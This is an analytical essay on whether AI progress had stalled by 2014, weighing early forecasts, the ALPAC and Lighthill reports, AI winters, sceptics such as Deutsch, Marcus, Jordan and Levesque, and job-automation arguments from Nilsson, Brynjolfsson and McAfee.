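# Had AI progress stalled by 2014? The evidence for and against

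## What AI had promised, and what "stalled" could mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as playing chess, translating a text or recognising a face. It took shape as a field around the Dartmouth Conference, a 1956 meeting of researchers in the United States. By 2014 the field was nearly sixty years old, and observers disagreed about what it had achieved. Some scientists and commentators held that it had little to show. Others pointed to work that machines had taken over from people, and a third group saw real but slow progress, no faster than in earlier decades.

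A narrow AI system does one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is a program that can only play chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which nobody had built by 2014, would be a machine that could learn and do the whole range of intellectual work that people can.

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. Its builders train it on examples rather than writing its rules by hand. The computer measures how far each output is from the right answer and adjusts the connections slightly to reduce the error. Deep learning, the method behind most of the field's gains after 2012, means training neural networks with many layers of units on large amounts of data. A benchmark is a fixed test with a score, such as labeling a set of photographs, that lets researchers compare systems over time.

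### The early forecasts

The best-known promises come from two of the field's pioneers, Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky. Simon told an audience in 1957 that machines could already think, learn and create, and that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years late. Simon's most famous forecast, usually cited from his *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), went further and said machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In *Computation* (1967), Minsky expected that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

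Luke Muehlhauser went back to the original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) finds that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate it. Simon's sentence, which Muehlhauser dates to 1960, comes from a passage about comparative advantage. Simon expected people to keep the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage over them, such as driving earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. That defence is only partly convincing, because comparative advantage can leave people with jobs even where machines beat them at everything, and Simon's technical claim covers "any work".

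Another popular quotation is less reliable. In a 1970 *Life* magazine article, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article is careless elsewhere, giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

Some people in and around the field were also sceptical. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that most of the work so far was experimental and had little practical use. At a panel in 1961, John McCarthy, a founder of AI, told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that his picture of computing was far too static, and Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". Most early AI papers made no forecast, so the surviving predictions may over-represent the people who were keen to make them.

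The earliest survey that Muehlhauser found dates from 1972 and covers 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the field. Of these, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The survey came too late to show what researchers had believed in 1960, and nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. It still matters to the dispute about broken promises, because by 2014 the deadline had clearly passed only for the 27% who expected such machines within 20 years.

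Muehlhauser guesses that a newcomer in the 1960s who spent under 15 hours on the subject, mostly talking to optimists like Simon and Minsky, could easily have come to believe them. After more than 40 hours, the same newcomer would probably have held views closer to those of Shannon and Pierce.

### Two official verdicts

Pierce went on to chair the committee that delivered the first of these verdicts. American government agencies had spent some $20 million in ten years on machine translation and related work, much of it aimed at Russian scientific papers, and wanted to know what to do next. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) judged the work by whether a computer could turn such a paper into useful English without a human editor. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that no system had done so for general scientific text, and that none would in the near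 future. In one experiment it cited, people who read unedited machine translations of physics text were 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. A group at Georgetown University had resorted to human editors after eight years of work, and the edited text cost more than an ordinary translation.

ALPAC also printed recent output next to sentences from a demonstration that Georgetown and IBM had given in 1954. The older sentences read better, but this doesn't show a decade of decline, because the test had become much harder. The 1954 program had worked on simple or selected sentences ("TNT is produced from coal"), while the newer ones worked on a real article about space biology. The committee reasonably called the good results on the easier test "deceptively encouraging".

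The committee recommended that the government keep supporting the study of language by computer, as science, without expecting practical translation from it soon. Few people seem to have noticed this recommendation. Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the committee's report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and left the public with the message that the whole enterprise was hopeless.

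The Science Research Council, which paid for university research in Britain, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months on the subject, and the council published his survey with replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). McCarthy pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but no specific papers.

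Lighthill sorted the field into three kinds of work. He credited the automation of particular tasks and computer models of the brain and nervous system with "respectable achievements", though both had delivered much less than researchers had hoped. Work on general-purpose robots, which was supposed to connect the other two, had gone even worse. He wrote that discoveries had not produced "the major impact that was then promised" in any part of the field.

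Lighthill singled out the combinatorial explosion as one general cause. The number of possibilities a program must search grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If there are ten options at each step, a six-step solution is one of a million possible sequences, and a nine-step solution is one of a billion. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore search only three steps further in the same time. Programs avoided this problem when their programmers built in a lot of human knowledge about one particular problem, as with DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. Lighthill had thus found both that results fell short of forecasts and that the successes did not generalise.

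He also asked whether it was fair to judge a field by its early hopes rather than by its achievements. He decided that some comparison with those hopes was justified, because respected scientists were still writing to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge might arrive in the 1980s.

### The AI winters

An AI winter is a period of slow progress and scarce research funding after AI fails to meet expectations. Historians usually date the first to the mid-1970s. Lighthill's survey led British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, cut its support for academic AI in 1973 and 1974. But the dating is disputable. Muehlhauser notes that Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

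Expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists, drove that boom. One of them, R1, configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Muehlhauser reads this second wave of hype as mostly promising useful narrow tools rather than human-level machines. The boom still ended badly. In 1984 the researcher Drew McDermott had warned colleagues at a panel discussion that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI Winter". In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran much of this software collapsed, and a year later a large American military programme cancelled new spending on AI. During the 1990s companies abandoned many of their expert systems.

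Funding and mood are therefore poor measures of ability. Funding can fall while programs are improving and rise when they have barely changed. In 1984, for example, Minsky and others complained that expert systems rested largely on twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. Worries about hype have also continued since the two AI winters. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) introduces the 1973 quarrel through today's argument over whether AI is a technological leap or a financial bubble.

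### What counts as "human-level"

The boldest promises compared machines with people, so checking them requires knowing what it means to match a person. In September 2014 the researcher Katja Grace opened an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with a list of ways the phrase "human-level AI" is unclear (Grace 2014, *Superintelligence Reading Group*). The first is cost. The phrase can mean a machine that does a task as well as a person at any cost, or one that does it as well for what a person would charge. The first kind of machine might arrive years before the second and change very little in the labour market. ALPAC had already encountered the problem of cost. The US Air Force was paying $36 per 1,000 Russian words for machine translation with human editing, when contract translators charged $33.

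It is also unclear whether the machine must do everything that anyone can be paid for or only mental work, and whether daydreaming counts. Grace also asks which humans, and how many, it has to match. Nearly everyone once worked in farming, so if the standard were replacing most people in their jobs, farm machinery would have met it long ago. On quality, AI Impacts (2014), a website on the future of AI to which Grace contributed, asks whether a machine would be human-level if it replaced every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply.

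Machines also gain skills at different speeds, which makes progress toward "human-level" AI hard to judge. A machine that had only just caught up with people at their last remaining strength would be far ahead of them in other skills. Grace (2015) notes in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that any such system built at the time would have been much better than people at arithmetic. If "human-level" means at least as good as a person at everything, machines don't reach it until they have the last skill, however many others they have already gained.

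### Four claims in one word

In the strict sense, a stall is a period in which AI's abilities stop improving or improve much more slowly. People use the word more loosely than that, and the sentence "AI has stalled" can make any of four claims:

1. AI's abilities have stopped improving.
2. They still improve, but more slowly than before.
3. They improve, but not towards general intelligence.
4. They improve, but fall short of what researchers promised.

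A program can fall short of what its makers promised even though its progress has neither stopped nor slowed. Suppose that in 2000 a company's translation program handles 20 of the 100 sentences in a fixed test, and the company promises that it will handle 90 by 2010. The program then gains five sentences every year and reaches 70 in 2010, 20 short of the target.

The program could also have reached 70 by gaining eight sentences a year until 2005 and two a year after that. It would have fallen just as far short of the promise, but its progress would have slowed. Someone who knew only the promise and the final score could not tell whether progress had slowed.

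The claim about general intelligence is harder to test, because the score does not settle it. On either route the program only translates. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, called it the "first-step fallacy" to assume that success with a simple system is the first step to an intelligent machine. On that view, even a perfect 100 might not bring such a machine closer. Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at MIT whom ALPAC consulted, had argued that machines would translate adequately only when they could "understand" the text. If he was right, a program that translated anything well would have gained some of the general ability that the critic finds missing. Two people can therefore agree on every score and still disagree about whether AI is progressing, as some did in 2014.

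## The case that AI had little to show

The flattest denial of progress came from David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing. In a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) posted in abridged form, Deutsch wrote that the attempt to build AGI "has made no progress whatever during the entire six decades of its existence". He didn't deny that game players, search engines and chatbots had improved, but he complained that such programs had taken over the name "AI" although they had nothing to do with the original goal. Of the four claims that people make with the word "stalled", his is an extreme form of the one about general intelligence.

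### A missing theory

Deutsch was sure that AGI is possible. He argued that the laws of physics let a general-purpose computer imitate any physical object in as much detail as anyone likes, given enough time and memory. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do what a brain does.

Deutsch thought nobody could write that program because nobody understood what it would have to do. In his view, people are distinctive because they create new explanations, for example that apples fall because space-time is curved. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that people do this by conjecture and criticism, which means they guess and then reject the guesses that fail. They don't get these explanations directly from observation, because nobody can see curvature by watching an apple fall.

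Deutsch thought AI researchers were designing machines to turn experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas or behaviour. He compared this to treating infectious disease by balancing the bodily humours. If the comparison holds, improving such programs brings AGI no closer, just as balancing the humours more exactly would bring a vaccine no closer. Deutsch said in a later talk that "progress in AI is not progress in AGI", as Clifford Siskin records in *Knowledge Creation and AI*.

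Deutsch nevertheless thought the breakthrough might need only one very good idea. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, so he reasoned that the instructions for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. This inference is weaker than it looks, because those differences build on an ape's brain, which can already see, control a body and learn by copying others. A programmer who starts from a bare computer may have to supply those abilities too.

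Ben Goertzel, who led an open-source project to build an AGI, replied that October in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*. He agreed that AGI was possible and that building narrow programs was a different task, but he saw no need for a philosophical breakthrough. He blamed slow computers, the small share of research money that went to AGI, and the difficulty of joining many components into one system when the behaviour of the whole depends on every part.

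If Goertzel was right, faster computers and more money should bring broader ability without any new theory of knowledge, whereas Deutsch's diagnosis implied that they would bring only better narrow programs. Neither could prove much in 2012, because Goertzel had no general system to point to and Deutsch had set a standard that no partial result could meet. By Deutsch's definition, a program that lacks even one of the cognitive abilities characteristic of people isn't an AGI, and he treated the crucial ability as something a program either has or lacks. By that standard, any AGI project has made "no progress" until it succeeds.

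Erik Larson, a technology writer, made much the same claim about general intelligence in November 2014, but with far less hope. *Yes, "We've Been Wrong About Robots Before," and We Still Are* (Larson, 2014) responded to a Bloomberg story's forecast that robots would catch up with people in 25 years. He described the limits of the usual examples of progress. Watson, the IBM system that had beaten human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, matched questions to answers by probability and was worthless at anything else. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that won the 1997 chess match, could do nothing else. Google's self-driving cars relied on very detailed street maps and a roof-mounted laser that cost $80,000. He argued that such systems differed in kind from a human mind, so a longer list of narrow successes would not close the gap.

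Larson expected machines to remain stupid about everyday matters for a very long time, "Maybe forever", and suspected a limit in the theory of computation. Deutsch had used the same theory to prove AGI possible. Larson's main evidence for a limit was that researchers had failed so far, but they would also have failed if they had lacked an idea or a fast enough computer.

### Old methods in new headlines

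Other sceptics made weaker claims. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2014) wrote *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* for *The New Yorker* in response to a front-page *New York Times* story about "brainlike" computers that learn from their mistakes. Marcus argued that teaching computers to do this was not new. The core idea went back to the Perceptron, a machine that Frank Rosenblatt built from neuron-like units in 1957, which the *Times* had also hailed as a revolution. Marcus also quoted a warning from Yann LeCun, a leading deep-learning researcher who had just taken charge of Facebook's AI laboratory, that AI had "died" about four times in five decades because people made wild claims and could not deliver.

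Marcus then tried Deeply Moving, a Stanford project that applied deep learning to film reviews. He thought it was probably the best publicly available system of its kind for understanding language, but it could do little more than classify a text as positive or negative. He gave it a review that called *American Hustle* sloppy and overlong but said the film still sent you out "on a cloud of rapture". The program rated the review very negative. His collaborator Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, typed in "This is not a book to be ignored", which it also rated negative.

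Two sceptics hand-picked a few sentences that show the program had a specific weakness with negation and mixed judgements, but such a sample can't be used to estimate how often it was wrong. The program also could not paraphrase a review or name something the reviewer had liked, which Marcus would expect a bright sixth-grader to be able to do.

His conclusions were moderate. He wrote that AI was in "much better shape" than during its earlier collapses, called deep learning exciting and granted that speech recognition was improving markedly. He said that work on understanding what a speaker means was advancing "more slowly" than speech recognition. He thought AI fell short of what newspapers and companies promised, and he doubted, without ruling it out, that the current methods would lead to human-level intelligence.

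Samir Chopra, a philosopher who had written a book on the legal status of artificial agents, answered in August 2014 that Marcus was following "a well-worn path". Since the Dartmouth conference, Chopra wrote, optimists had predicted human-level machines and sceptics had listed what machines couldn't do. Whenever a machine did one of those things, the sceptics said it had never been a real mark of intelligence. People in the field call this the AI effect. Marcus now took reading a newspaper as well as a person can as the mark of "true A.I."

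Chopra's more interesting objection was that Marcus treated understanding as a single hidden ingredient when he said that Deeply Moving "doesn't really understand anything". We say people understand a book because of what they can do with it, such as write about it, follow its instructions, and accept some of its implications while rejecting others. If a program could do all of that, Chopra saw no reason to deny that it understood. Since these are separate skills, engineers could work on them one at a time, though they would still have to combine them in one system.

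The charge of repetition doesn't refute Marcus, because an old criticism can still be correct. Chopra and Marcus also disagreed less about understanding than Chopra's tone suggests. Paraphrasing a review is the kind of visible skill Chopra wanted people to look for, and he said Marcus was right to concentrate on particular language tasks. His warning applies to critics who ask for something else once a program learns to paraphrase.

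### Michael Jordan and Newton's apple

The most eminent sceptic in the field was Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley. In an October 2014 interview for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (Gomes, 2014), he called deep learning "largely a rebranding of neural networks", an idea from the 1980s and, before that, the 1960s. The main success of the new wave was the convolutional network, which searches for the same small patterns in every part of an image, but researchers had already come up with it in the previous wave.

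He also disliked the talk about brains. Each artificial "neuron" multiplies its inputs *x* by adjustable weights *w*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve *f*:

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

With an S-shaped curve, this is logistic regression, a statistical method from the 1950s that had nothing to do with neurons.

Jordan was surely right about where the methods came from, but an old method can work much better once computers are faster and there is more data to train it on.

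Deep learning was good at identifying the object in a picture, but people can also cope with cluttered scenes and a huge number of categories, and consider what would happen if they sat on an object or put something on top of it. Jordan described these abilities as "far beyond the capability of today's machines". Machines had similar gaps in language. Google's search engine handled the word "not" badly, so a search for a city that is not near a river was unlikely to return a useful answer.

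Jordan used Newton's apple to explain how much of vision was still unsolved. When the apple fell, physicists learned something important about forces, but not all of physics. Deep learning likewise solved "a certain class of problems" in vision. The interview's introduction made the comparison harsher, placing computer vision no further along than physics had been when Newton sat under his tree. Someone who read only the introduction would have thought that Jordan saw almost no progress.

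Jordan objected on his Berkeley laboratory's blog, where he invited readers to look at the headline and first paragraph, guess what the interview contained, and then read it. On Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, a contributor who signed as Bob treated the affair as another case of journalists getting science wrong. Gomes replied in the comments that he had recorded the conversation and that Jordan had approved every word except the headline and introduction, which Jordan had not seen beforehand.

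Gomes defended the framing by listing some of Jordan's statements, and several do support it. Jordan had called it "patently false" that neuroscience lay behind deep learning, and he had predicted a "big-data winter" within two to five years. On vision, though, the list contains only his remark that many hard problems remained, which is much milder than the line about the apple tree. Gomes admitted that changing a word or two would have avoided the quarrel.

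In the interview, Jordan claimed only that AI fell short of its publicity. He expected "a slow accumulation of capabilities" in speech, vision and language, with no single moment when a new intelligence arrives. This view is close to that of the economist Robin Hanson and others who saw slow, steady progress. Jordan also described how narrow systems broaden, using the example of speech recognition, which had started with single words and slowly worked up to whole sentences. His account of speech does not support Larson's view that narrow successes could never add up to general ability.

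### The people behind the machine

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its work on recognising faces, and he knew and liked the techniques. In *The Myth Of AI*, a November 2014 talk for the website Edge, Lanier (2014) said that "the mythology is the problem, not the algorithms". By mythology he meant the belief that AI work is leading to a new form of life that will surpass us. He argued that this belief leads people to overpromise, and that the disappointment that follows brings on AI winters.

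Lanier's best example is translation. For three decades researchers looked for a compact set of rules that would turn one language into another, and failed to find one. In the 1990s a group at IBM and others instead gathered a huge collection of documents that people had already translated and had the computer match new text to it phrase by phrase. The results were imperfect but usable, and Lanier called them fantastic. But because slang, names and news change, the companies had to keep collecting fresh examples from millions of human translators, who didn't know about it and weren't paid. Machine translation therefore works partly by reusing these translators' work.

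Lanier's argument is a serious point about wages but a much weaker one about ability. People also learn a language from other speakers and keep picking up new words from them, and we don't conclude that they can't speak it. Lanier does show that a translation program in 2014 could not have kept up with new words if human translators had stopped working.

Lanier also argued that the success of a recommendation system is hard to measure. The system learns from what its users choose, but their choices depend partly on what it has already shown them. If more people watch the films it recommends, it may have become better at predicting their taste or better at steering it. He saw no way to tell which, because nobody had a comparison group that had never seen the recommendations. A higher success rate is therefore poor evidence that this kind of software has become more intelligent.

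Edge printed responses from 18 people, many of whom were more concerned with whether AI was dangerous than with whether it was advancing. The physicist Lee Smolin complained that people who feared AI offered only a prediction from Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, rejected that description in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). It replied that some branches of AI had moved fast lately and others had not, and that outside a few areas like chess, nobody had measured progress well enough to draw a curve of any shape. The institute also didn't fit Lanier's picture of believers who expect the machines any day now. It thought human-level AI would probably come later than leading AI scientists expected, and the median scientist in a recent survey gave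 even odds of it arriving by 2050.

The lack of measurements weakens the sceptics' case just as much, because without them nobody could show whether most of the field was progressing or had stalled.

The sharpest response came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. He said that AI research was accelerating rapidly, though he gave no figures, and that senior researchers were noticeably more optimistic than a few years before. He recalled that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of power from the atom as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The story shows that a leading scientist's denial can become outdated within a day, but it doesn't show how often that happens, and leading AI researchers have also made many promises that failed.

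### Right answers for the wrong reasons

One remedy for moving goalposts is to agree on a test before anyone has built a machine that passes it. In his prize lecture *On our best behaviour*, Hector Levesque (2014), a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, explained why good tests are hard to find. He focused on the "cheap trick", a shortcut that produces the right answer without the thinking a person would need.

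Alan Turing had proposed conversation as the test of a thinking machine, but conversation gives programs many chances to use such tricks. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a 2012 paper by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, gives the example of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. A therapist can say very little except "go on" without seeming odd, so some users believed they were talking to a real one. At the Loebner competition, a yearly contest based on Turing's idea, judges had five minutes with each conversation partner. The winning programs filled the time with jokes, puns and canned small talk, and avoided direct answers.

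Direct questions rule out that trick, but programs can use others. In the lecture Levesque asked whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. A person who has never considered the question can work out that it couldn't, because crocodiles have short legs and the hedges are high. A program can reach the same answer by searching a large body of text for crocodiles in steeplechases, finding none, and assuming that whatever nobody mentions doesn't happen. But nobody writes about gazelles in steeplechases either, so the program would also answer no for a gazelle, which could presumably clear the hedges.

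In his article, Larson borrowed the question, using an alligator, as an example of something big data cannot answer. Levesque worried about nearly the opposite, that a program could answer it and an observer who saw only the correct answer would give the program too much credit.

Levesque and his colleagues designed the Winograd schema to make such tricks useless. The name honours Terry Winograd, who published an example of the type in 1972. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words. Each mentions two people or things, followed by a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either, and the change of wording reverses the answer. Here is one half of a pair:

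"The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big."

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. To work this out, a reader has to know that the trophy is supposed to go inside the suitcase, and that an object fits only inside something larger than itself. Since the trophy didn't fit, either it was too big or the suitcase was too small, so "too big" must describe the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase, even though the grammar and word order stay the same.

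A program might try a simple trick on this pair, such as always choosing the first noun, or the noun that appears more often near words about size. "Big" and "small" occur in much the same surroundings, so the program will probably choose the trophy both times and be right once. The test shows only one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so over many pairs the program gets about half right, no better than chance.

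Larson quoted another of Levesque's sentences, in which a large ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of styrofoam, and said that no existing system had any chance of answering correctly. But any system can guess between the ball and the table and be right half the time, so a single question proves nothing. Levesque and colleagues suggested asking 50 questions, which would take a person about 25 minutes. Someone who guesses has roughly a two-in-a-billion chance of getting 45 or more right.

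Writing good schemas takes care. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", with "carcinogenic" as the alternative word, is a flawed schema. Pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic, so a program can pair the words and ignore the rest of the sentence. A sentence in which a race car overtakes a school bus "because it was going so fast" has a similar flaw, since people often mention race cars and speed together. The designers replaced the race car with a delivery truck.

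Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern hoped the finished Winograd Schema Challenge would be "Google-proof", meaning that no simple statistics from a large body of text would solve it. They had little evidence for this prediction. They gave no program's score on the schemas, and when they checked sentences against Google's search result counts, they warned that such counts are notoriously unreliable. They thought the most promising route was to write common-sense knowledge in a formal language and have programs reason with it.

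"The Winograd Schema Challenge" also gives two views of what a pass would mean. It says "so be it" if statistical methods turn out to work better, but elsewhere it says that a system using statistics alone, with no knowledge of the world, would not be within the spirit of the test. The two statements are consistent only if statistics can't supply knowledge of the world. Whether statistics can do so became a practical question some years later, when language models trained on large amounts of text solved the schemas.

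Levesque's sceptical case is the most useful because he named in advance something that would count against it. Levesque and colleagues credit statistical methods with decades of success in summarising texts and answering questions, but on limited tasks that generally did not extend to deeper reasoning. He didn't say that programs had stopped improving. Like Deutsch's, his claim is about general intelligence, but it allows progress to be measured, since a program could score 60% on Levesque's test one year and 70% the next.

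### If the premises are true

Sceptics said that nobody had a theory of how people create explanations, the celebrated methods were decades old, newspapers oversold them, translation programs relied on the work of human translators, and machines passed tests by using tricks. If all of this was true, AI in 2014 fell well short of what its promoters had promised, and its successes up to then were weak evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

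These arguments do not show that improvement in AI's abilities had stopped or slowed. Showing either would require measurements of the same ability at different dates, and none of these writers offered any. Marcus and Jordan said that some abilities were getting better.

The claim about general intelligence also assumes that nobody can build such a machine without first understanding how it would think. Deutsch believed this, but human brains evolved without anyone understanding how they would think. Engineers who train a network on examples also leave much of the design to trial and error, so they might make more progress than one would expect from their theories. The sceptics' facts also don't settle how long it would take to build a general machine. Deutsch and Larson both noted that no such machine existed, but Deutsch concluded that one idea might be missing, while Larson concluded that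 general machines might never come.

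## The case from work that machines had taken over

The sceptics compared AI with a general mind and found it far behind. Several economists and computer scientists looked instead at the work that machines had taken over from people, and this gave them a better opinion of the field. None of them set the argument out step by step, but it goes roughly like this:

1. A task took intelligence when people did it.
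2. A machine now does the task well enough for someone to pay for it.
3. So the machine has some of the ability that people needed for the task.
4. The list of such tasks is growing.
5. So AI is making real progress.

People had argued this way for decades. During the expert-systems boom, Nils Nilsson (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, described a new class of machines for tasks of "reasoning, judgment, and perception" that previously only humans could do. The boom collapsed three years later. Nilsson may still have been right about the tasks, but what machines can do at one date is a poor guide to how fast they will take on more.

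### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson later turned the idea into a measurement. In a 2005 paper, which Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes at length, he proposed replacing Turing's conversation test with an "employment test", which AI would pass when programs could do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Until then, the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably would measure progress.

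Nilsson's sample of jobs, which he showed again in the lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), came from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs that included financial examiner, computer programmer, roofer's helper, dishwasher and marriage counsellor. If machines could do 150 of 1,500 jobs acceptably, AI would score 10%. Nilsson expected some colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of them, and he answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

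The test allows partial credit, unlike Deutsch's definition of AGI. Employers are also harder to fool than a judge who chats with a program for five minutes.

Nilsson first required machines to do the jobs, but later required only that people be able to automate them, as MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) points out. One reason was that many jobs will disappear, as buggy-whip making did. AI Impacts gives similar advice, "Think feasibility, not adoption", and would ignore roles such as juror, where being human is itself an advantage. The change is sensible, since a company may keep its staff for reasons of price or law. But it makes the score harder to establish, because someone has to judge whether a machine could do a job it isn't doing, instead of just checking a payroll. MIRI suggested a vocational exam for every job, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's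 licence. Without such exams, nobody could say what AI's score was in 2005 or whether it had risen by 2014.

Counting whole jobs also hides a lot of change, because machines usually take over some of a job's tasks and leave the rest. In *Dancing with Robots* (2013), the economists Levy and Murnane divide washing the dishes into six tasks, from clearing the table to stacking the cabinet, and a dishwasher does four of them.

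They also describe a car whose air conditioning blew warm air whenever the car stopped at a light. The compressor, refrigerant and electrical signals all tested normal. Someone repairing the car after a collision had swapped two wires, so the radiator fan ran backwards and blew hot air onto the condenser. Computers had taken over much of the routine testing in garages by then, but they could not have found that fault, and the job of mechanic still added nothing to Nilsson's measure.

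A high score would not necessarily mean general intelligence, either. A separate program for each of 1,500 jobs would score 100%, even if none of them could learn another job. Nilsson, who proposed counting jobs, did not think that every newly automated job brought a general machine closer. In the abstract of his paper, reproduced in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), he argued against pursuing the goal with special-purpose systems. He wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn a job as people do. In his 2008 lecture, he listed fields that were using AI tools, from genomics to business, and then said that little work was going into human-level AI.

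### Lists of tasks

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both at MIT, made the optimistic case in two popular books. *Race Against the Machine* (2011) argued that technology was speeding up innovation while leaving many kinds of workers behind. For *The Second Machine Age* (2014), they toured technology companies, rode in Google's driverless car, and saw Watson and a factory robot called Baxter. Prospect's review, *Is technology set to steal your job?*, likens these test centres and laboratories to a World's Fair. The comparison is apt because exhibitors choose what to show. A demonstration can show that a machine does something, but not how often it fails.

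*Robots will stay in the back seat in the second machine age* (McAfee and Brynjolfsson, 2014), a newspaper article published that January, mentioned machine abilities that readers could try for themselves, such as transcribing and translating ordinary speech.

Computer scientists took up the economists' argument in 2013. Moshe Vardi wrote in *The Great Robotics Debate*, an editorial in *Communications of the ACM*, that machines were not yet more intelligent than people but were becoming intelligent enough to have a major effect on the job market. Earlier that year he had predicted that by 2045 they would be able to do "a very significant fraction" of human work, if not all of it.

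Vardi quoted a list by the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff of seventeen things that "smart machines" now did for people, including collecting tolls, giving directions, answering phones, flying planes, writing wills, rocking babies and shining shoes. To give directions, a program has to search through a huge number of possible routes, while shining a shoe takes only a motor and a brush. The list also includes "teach our children", though machines did only a small part of that job. Adding a few more items of this sort would tell us almost nothing about AI, so the claim that the list is growing depends heavily on what people include.

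Henrik Christensen, a professor of robotics at Georgia Tech, publicly disagreed with Vardi about employment, arguing that automation was still creating more jobs than it destroyed. Mangu-Ward's *Will They Take Our Jobs?* reports McAfee's gloomier prediction that this time no boom in demand for human labour would make up for the losses. Neither claim shows what the machines could do. A robot that takes over a welder's work can still weld if its maker hires ten people, and a mass layoff wouldn't prove that the robot was intelligent.

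### Google's cars

Driving made a much better example than most of the seventeen, because two experts had said beforehand that computers would struggle with it. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Levy and Murnane argued that programmers could reproduce human perception, pattern recognition and conceptual knowledge only within narrow practical limits. The writer Nicholas Carr, who found their argument convincing, recalls in a passage on the website Farnam Street that they singled out driving on the open road. In October 2010, Google announced that its cars were driving themselves on public roads. Prospect reports that the car had covered more than 100,000 miles on real roads without a crash by the time Brynjolfsson and McAfee took their ride.

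Since Levy and Murnane had committed themselves in advance, nobody could accuse the optimists of picking an easy task afterwards.

The cars still had a lot of help. Levy and Murnane noted in 2013 that people had edited the cars' detailed maps by hand, and that the maps covered only the limited number of roads where Google was testing. They also noted that a human driver sat inside to handle emergencies, so both the car and its driver contributed to the crash-free record. MIRI called the maps one of a series of "cheats". It also wrote that Google had mapped almost every road in the country, which doesn't fit Levy and Murnane's account from a month earlier and is probably an exaggeration.

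The cars also lacked common sense. Levy and Murnane imagine a softball rolling into the street. A laser detects a ball three and a half inches across, which isn't dangerous in itself. An experienced driver would brake because a child may be running after it.

Levy and Murnane's 2004 forecast was wrong about part of the task of driving. Maps can show a car where the lane is, but not a van pulling out in front of it, so Google's engineers had to give the car some of the perception that Levy and Murnane had thought so hard to program. The forecast was still right in 2014 about driving anywhere, in any conditions, without a person to take over. Although their later account could look like an excuse, one could test it by taking away the maps and the human driver and seeing what the car could still do. MIRI thought that an AI scientist of the 1960s might have taken a car like Google's as a sign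 that AGI had arrived, and concluded that we are bad at guessing which tasks require AGI.

### Tractors and windshields

Katja Grace's example of farm machinery is a problem for any argument that judges machine intelligence by paid work, because nobody thinks a tractor or a threshing machine is intelligent. In the notes for her *Superintelligence Reading Group*, Grace adds that companies already pay more for some machines than they would pay a person, so in that sense a microscope might count as "super-human". Such payments show that a machine is useful, but they don't measure its ability to reason.

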